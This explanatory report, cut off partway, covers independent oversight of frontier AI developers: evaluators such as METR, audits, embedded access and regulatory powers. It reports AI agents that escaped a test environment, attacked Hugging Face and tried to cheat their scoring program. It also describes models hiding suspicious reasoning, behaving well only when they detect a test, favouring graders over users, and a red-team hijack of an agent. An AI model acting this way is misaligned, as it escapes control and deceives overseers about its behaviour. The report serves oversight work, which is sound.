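# Independent oversight of advanced AI: monitoring bodies, red-teaming and missing professional standards

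## What counts as an oversight body for advanced AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated and also let in three outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt counted about 700 agents in the attack and traced it to the agents' attempts to cheat the program that scored their test.

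For six days those three people did the work of an oversight body, an organisation outside a developer's line of command that examines the developer's systems or practices and reports what it finds. The developers in question are frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build models at or near the most capable level of the day.

Demand for outside checks comes from a practical difficulty. Much of the evidence on whether such a company manages its risks is confidential: how it trained a model, what its own tests showed, how its staff use models that nobody outside has seen. Some of that evidence would help criminals or competitors if the company published it. Customers, insurers and governments therefore cannot check for themselves, and they have reason to doubt a company that marks its own work. What they want is assurance, or justified confidence in a claim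 they cannot verify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that independent examiners with access to confidential material can supply it, as financial auditors do for investors. (Brundage's own institute, AVERI, exists to promote such audits, so the paper is advocacy as well as analysis.)

### What the term leaves out

"Oversight" has another meaning in European law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to build them so that a person can supervise them in use. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying too readily on its output, override it and stop the system. A recruiter who overrules a ranking is exercising human oversight in this sense. She judges one decision of one system, probably works for the company that uses the software, and doesn't learn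 through her job how the developer trained or tested it, whereas an oversight body examines the developer. Supervising single decisions is also difficult at the frontier because there can be too many agents to supervise. The experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack launched tens of thousands of them, far more than any staff could approve step by step.

A developer's internal safety team looks at the right things and usually sees more of them than any outsider, but its members work for the people whose plans they may have to obstruct. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, is made up of staff who advise the company's leadership on whether safeguards are adequate. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure on such teams to narrow a review or sign off early when a launch date approaches. They add that, even without such pressure, a close-knit group can stop noticing problems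 it has agreed not to worry about. An internal team is the first party, while a third party is neither the developer nor its customer.

Board committees are harder to classify. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, ranks above the executives and can hold back a release, which METR cannot do. But it is part of the structure it oversees, and it has no general duty to tell the public what it learns. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, describes safety and security decisions as the narrow domain where the non-profit behind the company kept total control, and argues that the non-profit must answer for the handling of the July incident. If the group is right, the public knows whom to hold responsible but still needs someone other than the non-profit to find out what happened.

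### Six kinds of checking

People commonly conflate the activities of these bodies. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", although evaluating and auditing are different jobs. The easiest way to recognise each kind of checking is by the question it is meant to answer.

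An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Testers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered, among other things, long stretches of autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The results describe the model under test conditions, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to be sure such results mean much in other settings.

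An audit asks "Are the company's claims true, and do its practices meet stated criteria?" It needs a yardstick fixed in advance and ends in a reported conclusion. A close example is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which checked Anthropic's published account of the risk that AI might take over AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. That is how an auditor reasons, with a claim on one side and a criterion on the other, but METR called the work a review, and the threshold it used was one that Anthropic had written for itself. An accepted outside yardstick is still missing: no standard exists for what a rigorous audit of a frontier developer involves, according to Krywko, in *Can independent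 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Continuous monitoring checks whether an earlier audit's conclusions still hold. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. In November 2026 OpenAI signed an agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, to have Goodfire's researchers analyse OpenAI's models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own staff, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It is certainly a form of monitoring, but whether it counts as oversight depends on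 how much Goodfire publishes.

In an inspection, an examiner enters the premises and chooses what to examine. The standard example is banking, where supervisors keep resident examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself drew this comparison when it gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools. The METR researchers have similar working arrangements, but they came by invitation and lack a bank examiner's regulatory powers.

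An incident investigation establishes what happened and why. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page account and outside investigators published a 91-page report on the same day (Fortune, 2026). In the outside report, Wijk and colleagues reconstructed what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs were out of scope, so the report does not judge whether the company had been careless, which would require an audit.

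Red-teamers play the adversary and look for ways to make a system fail. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the combined attack worked about half the time. A red team needs to find only one way in, whereas an evaluation might have reported that the product usually resists attack.

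Oversight work does not always fit one category. In October 2025, METR published a review of experiments in which OpenAI had tried to retrain its open model gpt-oss as a malicious user might, to see whether the model could become dangerous (METR, 2025). METR examined the design of the test and made 17 recommendations. This resembles peer review in science, except that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is also hard to classify. It measures how much AI speeds up a company's research, so it resembles an evaluation, but its subject is an organisation rather than a model. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly enough to include organisations. Keeping the word for tests of models, however, makes it harder to mistake a good test score for a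 finding about the company.

### Who does the checking

The bodies now at work fall into five kinds, the last of which lies at or beyond the edge of the definition.

- State institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States, test models for governments under voluntary agreements with developers.
- Regulators have legal powers over developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act and can demand information from them.
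- Independent research organisations, most of them non-profits, tend to specialise: METR in the risks of autonomous AI, Apollo Research in models that covertly work against their developers, Transluce in methods for examining model behaviour, SecureBio in biological risks.
- Commercial firms sell evaluation alongside other services. Accenture will examine Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty, and Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced a role testing models with methods developed jointly with the US institute.
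- Company organs include OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in Anthropic who elect directors to its board.

An organisation's type is a poor guide to the terms on which it works. METR and SecureBio are both non-profits that examine Anthropic, but SecureBio needs the company's approval before it publishes, according to Infobae, and METR does not. Commercial firms also vary in their ties to AI developers. Accenture, for example, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which Tom's Guide highlights in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

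### From informal tests to embedded evaluators

Outside testing of unreleased frontier models began more as an informal favour than as a system. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. Anthropic allowed a similar pilot with its model Claude. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists these two assessments first and records whether the developer took part in each later one. OpenAI took part in the assessment of GPT-4o, for example, while METR studied the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement.

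After some people took its early pilot evaluations for audits, METR said publicly that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should regard it as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It gave three reasons. The work was under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Its findings were not formally expected to influence the decision to release. It also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. According to OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was more capable in some relevant respects.

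This statement is a good test of the definitions, because METR was outside the line of command and did examine the model, so a looser definition would have included the pilots. They fall short for three reasons, none of which concerns the testers' skill. They fail on reporting, because an examiner who may tell only the company is a consultant, however independent in spirit. They also fail as audits, because the company had no criteria to meet and no conclusion was published. They were only an evaluation of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), and by METR's account an incomplete one.

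The British and US governments set up the first AI safety institutes in 2023, since renamed the AI Security Institute and CAISI. Other countries followed, and Scale AI later counted a network of ten nations, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and Canada. In 2024, OpenAI promised the US institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes' tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. This is evidence that such testing can be useful, but because the institutes had access by agreement, it does not show what would happen if a developer disagreed with a finding.

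After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 12 September that frontier companies bring in outside evaluators, with access comparable to that of their own risk teams and a right to publish. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Third-party examiners who work inside a developer with roughly the same access as the relevant employees are called embedded evaluators. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. California has meanwhile passed laws on standards for evaluators and a public register of them.

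Anthropic first named Accenture's Faculty. In mid-October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but judges that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators get less access than employees.

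METR has gained access and freedom to publish, though unevenly. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a METR review they had agreed to write before the new terms existed. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. For the November assessment of research acceleration, METR saw far more and freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR does much better on the reporting test than it did in the GPT-4 pilot, when it had no right to tell outsiders anything. Readers of the November assessment still have to trust METR about much that they cannot check.

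How far anyone should rely on that body's word, or on that of any other body listed above, depends on matters the definition leaves open. These include what the examiner can compel a developer to do, what happens if the developer refuses, how much the examiner gets to see, and who pays for the work. It also matters which skills the work takes, who has them, and whose standards anyone could use to judge that an examiner had done the job badly.

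## Authority: the powers an oversight body needs

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six after OpenAI agreed to further visits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might work inside AI companies, reports that they still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators had no power to insist on more. Access that depends on a company's permission can be generous, as the four extra days were, but the company can end it at any time.

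Authority is what an oversight body can do, or make a developer do, when the developer objects. Some of it comes from statute and some from contract. A contract binds the company that signed it, but the company can decline to renew, and a non-profit might have to sue a far richer opponent to enforce its rights.

It helps to distinguish five powers an oversight body can hold: to enter and demand evidence, to publish, to escalate, to require correction and to halt. Each tends to take more of the decision away from the developer than the one before, but a body can hold a later power without an earlier one. Bank examiners, for instance, can force a bank to change its practices but publish almost nothing about it.

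### What each power is for

If an examiner cannot enter a developer's premises and demand evidence, the developer chooses when the review happens and what the examiner sees. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that can decide case by case whether to commission a review may do so mostly when it expects a favourable result. A fixed timetable is better, but it gives staff time to tidy the documents. Inspectors of food and drug factories avoid this problem by arriving unannounced. Such visits would be expensive for an AI company if it had to pause or alter a large training run to accommodate them.

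The power to publish determines who learns the result of a review. A company and its evaluator could agree to announce only that a review took place, which readers might mistake for a pass. They could also agree to an exit clause that lets the company block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the work. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause might bring in reluctant companies. However, it would also let a company suppress the findings that the public most needs to see.

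Escalation means taking a finding to someone with more authority than the people who first received it. Without a way to do this, a report of a serious fault may go no further than the team whose work it concerns.

An examiner who can publish and escalate findings but cannot require corrections can only give advice, though advice often works. During a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR researcher found that the company's monitoring system was missing the activity of subagents, which are AI agents launched by other agents. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than a day. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, the second covering changes it expected the company to make to the public text. Both corrections were easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if the remedy were to retrain a model or miss a launch.

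The power to halt lets an examiner pause a developer's work while the two sides are still arguing. Without it, the examiner may win the argument a month after the developer has finished the training run or put the model to work on its own research. Mistakes also do more harm with this power than with any other, because a company that stops for no good reason can't get the lost weeks back.

### Inspectors who need no invitation

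Nuclear inspectors' access resembles METR's arrangement with Anthropic even more closely than bank supervisors' access does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and its inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, requires operators to give them access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. The rule also forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Reactor operators have been legally required for decades to provide the "employee-like access" that AI companies began to offer as a concession in 2026.

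A resident inspector cannot shut down a reactor on her own. She reports to the NRC, which can order the operator to correct a fault or suspend operation. It can make the order take effect immediately and hear objections later. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The inspector has influence in an ordinary week because the operator knows the NRC can do this.

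Bank examiners also have a legal right of entry. Under 12 USC 481 they can examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keeps a continuous presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. It can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. But its examination reports are confidential, so the public has to trust the examiner's judgement without seeing the evidence. People tolerate this partly because the examiner can get a fault fixed without publicity. An evaluator such as METR has no power to order anything and needs publicity to get faults fixed, so redactions limit its influence more than confidentiality limits a bank examiner's.

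Statutory powers are no use if nobody exercises them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

### Europe, Illinois and Washington

The nearest thing to such an inspectorate for AI is the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These are models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can do many different tasks. The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its powers reach most of the way up the ladder:

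- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a model's provider.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or to the source code. It may do this when documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most capable models.
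- Article 93 lets it call on the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 sets the price of refusal, a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the Commission strong control over the sale of a model but weaker control over how it is built, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

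The powers also belong to the Commission alone. The role of outside evaluators is set out in the Code of Practice, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with exceptions such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company picks the evaluator, and if it then obstructs the work, the evaluator depends on the AI Office choosing to act.

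Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements, so a company can't skip a year in which it expects bad results. But the audit covers only compliance, and a company could meet every requirement while training a model with a dangerous fault. California's recent laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal mainly with the evaluators.

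At federal level, the main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Its signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*. The accord covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over which risks outsiders investigate and what is made public. The accord gives auditors no legally enforceable powers, because a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break its promise without breaking the law.

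The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an inquiry into the AI companies. It can legally compel them to hand over documents and can act against a company that deceives the public. The inquiry could reveal a good deal about past conduct, but it does not place inspectors inside the companies and cannot by itself order a developer to fix a model.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

Evaluators in the United States can compel very little, so most of their influence comes from publishing. METR's November 2026 report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much influence publishing gives them.

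METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them data on its training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones. It also let them interview employees. Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

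The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80 per cent of it came from the use of AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

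The doubling may be an overestimate. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its researchers changed their minds about this several times during the work and said they were not confident in the conclusion.

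METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. The public version was heavily redacted under Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information. In exchange, METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the choice in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that an exact account of what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give others a road map. He added, "That would make the risks METR is worried about worse." The argument has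 some force, since rivals could probably use such an account. But it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell whether the company made a given deletion for safety or commercial reasons.

METR itself thought this left readers too dependent on its judgement, because the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. A competent reader's summary would have been a fair substitute if the evidence had clearly supported one interpretation, but another competent reader might have understood this evidence differently.

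Even in this form, the report corrected the record. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that document was less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and said publicly that the August report "overall understates" what was happening. Nobody outside the company could have learned this from the public text.

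Anthropic let that sentence stand within weeks of a planned stock market flotation, which is some evidence that METR is really free to state its conclusions. But this was a fairly gentle test, because McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and Anthropic's chief executive had spent the autumn arguing that AI was advancing too fast. Anthropic would have more trouble accepting a finding that its safeguards were poor.

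The written terms for METR's embedded team, announced in October, are better. Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks, incidents or its own practices and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. McCandlish says the November assessment was separate from that arrangement, so it did not test the new terms. They might not have preserved much of the deleted evidence, though METR could have publicly called the deletions unjustified. Dario Amodei's September proposal to limit redactions would still let developers remove commercially sensitive information, which was one of McCandlish's reasons for the November deletions.

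An evaluator could publish a redacted report and give a government body a much fuller one. Charnock and colleagues suggest this for serious cases, as part of a wider escalation scheme.

### Taking a finding over the developer's head

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for managing risk, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against the policy. Cotra can argue her reading in public, but METR can't settle the question because Anthropic set the threshold and decides whether it has been crossed.

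Charnock and colleagues propose escalating such disagreements in steps. A serious finding would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then, if the problem persisted, to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Exceptional cases, such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety, would go to a government.

Each step has its own weakness. At Anthropic, the senior employee who would hear a complaint is the responsible scaling officer, currently McCandlish. He may well be the best-informed person to judge it, but an evaluator who objected to the November redactions would be taking the complaint to the man who defended them. A board has more power but usually less knowledge, and if it learns of a problem only through management, it hears management's version. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026),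 an open letter with more than 100 signatories, therefore asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" between evaluators and boards. Escalation to a government is the only step that goes outside the company, but Charnock and colleagues concede that it is also the most likely to deter companies from hosting evaluators.

These routes are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluator. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*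 (2026). Balesni said OpenAI complained in his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI, however, said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). The company has not published details, and the researchers say they did not receive any.

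Neither side has released enough for outsiders to decide between these accounts. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the company signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November, so it has not pulled back, at least formally. Whatever OpenAI's motive, colleagues who don't know which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired have good reason to keep all of them short.

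The law gives such an employee little protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain AI company staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or colleagues with the power to act, but it does not cover reports to private evaluators. Nuclear workers have stronger protection because 10 CFR 50.7 prohibits an operator from punishing an employee who gives the NRC information about possible violations. Much of the AI debate has instead been about protecting evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum, for example, wants them to be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

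A company could help its staff considerably by putting in writing what they may tell an evaluator. Any later dispute would then at least be about a rule both sides had already seen. Anthropic has made a start by encouraging employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News.

### A fault in mid-training

Suppose an evaluator working inside an AI developer examines samples from a training run and finds a misconfigured reward. The model scores higher when its written reasoning looks harmless, so it is learning to leave out thoughts that would look suspicious. The developer's researchers think the effect is small and want to finish the run, which has three weeks left.

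Charnock and colleagues explain that signs of a model covertly pursuing its own aims can increase during training and later disappear, because the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. A test of the finished model might then find nothing. If the evaluator is right, a three-week delay could destroy the evidence as well as worsen the fault.

An evaluator with METR's terms at Anthropic could raise the alarm internally and then publish, subject to redactions. The right to publish would not oblige the company to pause. Charnock and colleagues recommend public reports at least quarterly, but on that schedule the run could easily end before anyone outside the company read about the problem. The evaluator's best chance of getting a pause would be to find a sympathetic executive or director.

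The European Commission would have difficulty acting in time. The developer could claim the exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could answer that its guidelines count a model's life from the start of the main training run, and that signatories of the Code of Practice have promised to assess risks throughout. Even if the Commission won, somebody would have to tell it about the fault, and the evaluator's confidentiality agreement might forbid this. Its clearest power, to keep the model off the European market, would apply at release, and a developer that used the model only for its own research might never release it.

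In Illinois, the annual auditor might find the fault months later. She would then have to determine whether the company had breached SB 315, which is far from certain. An evaluator hired under the White House Accord would have whatever rights the contract contained. The FTC might investigate later if the developer had publicly claimed that its training was free of such errors.

Under nuclear regulation, the inspector would call the NRC, which could order an immediate stop and hear the operator's objections afterwards. In every AI regime described here, the run continues while the evaluator tries to find and persuade someone who can stop it.

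### The case against binding powers

Opponents of binding powers can reply that the evaluator in this story might be wrong. METR's experience partly supports them. Its researchers had eleven weeks and very good access, yet they changed their minds about bottlenecks several times and still disagreed with one another at the end. An order issued in the third week could have rested on a view they had dropped by the sixth. This is a good argument against letting an evaluator stop a training run on first suspicion. It is a weaker argument against a short pause that a second body must quickly confirm or lift, especially where the evidence may not last, as with the misconfigured reward.

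A related worry is that a regulator used to months of correspondence would always be examining an outdated system. By METR's figures, progress is now twice as fast as before, so an annual audit covers what used to be two years of progress. But slow procedures are a reason to keep examiners on site, as nuclear and banking regulators do. Anthropic fixed its monitoring bug within a day, which suggests that correction can keep up when the examiner is already there.

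Companies object that oversight would put their secrets at risk, and critics sometimes underrate this objection. Every additional person with access to a developer's systems could leak information, and an evaluator who works on site will see confidential material that she didn't ask for. But as banking shows, an agency can demand evidence and act on it without releasing it, so the objection is mainly an argument against wide publication. A government copy of a frontier developer's secrets would still attract spies. Examiners could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises and machines.

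Governments may not have the people to use such powers well. Few specialists understand frontier training runs, and many of them have ties to the companies. An agency that can halt a run but can't follow the technical dispute will either never use its power or use it badly. The Commission's right to appoint outside experts helps, but an official still has to decide which expert to believe. This is a reason to start with powers to obtain evidence and protection for the people who supply it. A mistaken demand for documents wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken halt could delay a company by months. An agency that has spent a few years reading the documents should also order fewer mistaken halts.

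In the United States the obstacle is also political. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, Scripps News reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that both the president and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Speed has been one clear advantage of self-policing. METR was inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's proposal, while the first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away. Companies might also stop inviting evaluators if doing so risked a report to the government.

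That last risk exists only while hosting an evaluator is optional. Voluntary arrangements are also weakest when an evaluator advises stopping a training run, because a developer that does so loses ground to rivals that carry on. A legal power to halt training would apply to its American rivals too, but not to developers abroad, so a company that stopped on an inspector's order could still fall behind foreign developers.

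## Access: what evaluators must see, and what they have been shown

A right to demand evidence is useful only to an examiner who knows what to ask for. A frontier developer holds at least seven kinds of evidence, and each can answer questions that the others can't:

- Model outputs are the answers a model gives to prompts. They may include its raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which customers often see only in summary.
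- Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. With them, an evaluator can observe the model's internal activity or train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.
- Checkpoints show how the model's behaviour changed during training.
- Training data include the tasks and scoring rules that rewarded the model, and so reveal what the company encouraged, deliberately or not.
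- Logs record what models did in training, in tests and in the company's daily work.
- Documents include safety assessments, incident reports and records of who approved what.
- Staff can explain what the documents leave out, and which of them the company really follows.

Access to any of these can be query-only, partial or full. With query-only access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Partial access adds some non-public material, usually chosen by the company. With full access, an evaluator can see whatever an employee doing similar work could see and is free to ask for more.

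METR (2026) had partial access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It sent prompts through an API, a connection for outside software, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a version of the model without the usual guardrails and answered a questionnaire. This was much more than a customer gets, but all of it came from OpenAI, which also had to approve what METR published.

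### What a test of the finished model misses

Most outside evaluations have tested models through an API, shortly before or after release. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that this was not enough for a serious audit. Apollo Research, one of the groups that worked on the paper, explained its main distinction in a note, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). A black-box test examines only what goes into a model and what comes out, while white-box methods look inside for the reasons behind its behaviour. Casper and colleagues pointed out that access to the weights also lets an auditor mount stronger attacks and retrain the model. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the code, data, documentation and internal test results that show how the company built the model.

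Their argument has become more pressing because models are now better at recognising when they are being tested. Apollo Research (May 2026) warned about this ability, known as evaluation awareness. A model that can both deceive people and recognise a test could behave well during the test and differently in use.

Two models may refuse every harmful request in a test, one because it has learned to refuse such requests and the other because it has learned to refuse them when it thinks it is being watched. Their answers are identical, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by reading more answers. With checkpoints from training, the evaluator can find out when the refusals began and whether the model started to mention tests at about the same time. The training data may show that the scoring rules rewarded the model for appearing to behave well. Logs of real work can show what the model did when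 it had no reason to suspect a test.

Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage anyone relied heavily on artificial scenarios designed to tempt a misaligned model. METR reviewed the case and thought the model might recognise the scenarios as artificial. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the risk was very low. But it added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that evaluators cannot have before a release.

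Some faults are visible only as a trend across checkpoints. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models can come to favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions. This tendency can grow during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this research among the studies that led to Apollo's current work at OpenAI. Testing only the last checkpoint might have caught the preference but could not have shown that training was strengthening it.

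Internal deployment creates another gap in access. A developer may use a new model in its own research well before release, with permissions that no customer has. The danger depends on what the model can reach, what the company's monitoring software detects and whether anyone reads the alerts. An API test reveals none of this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so an outside check timed for the public launch would have come too late.

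Apollo Research therefore wants third parties to examine training runs themselves and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. It accepts that developers know far more about their own runs than an outsider could learn. But an outside group would bring knowledge of how models learn to deceive, which isn't central to building a product. The group could spread the cost of acquiring that knowledge across several companies, though only if they give it access.

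The people arguing for deeper access are a fairly small circle, and many work for evaluators. Apollo and METR staff helped write Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing, and Casper co-wrote both that paper and Charnock and colleagues' study of embedded assessments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. However, Anthropic, which has to provide the access, has accepted the main point and says it wants to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

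### How much an auditor takes on trust

An examiner with less access has to take more of the company's claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an audit depends on that trust.

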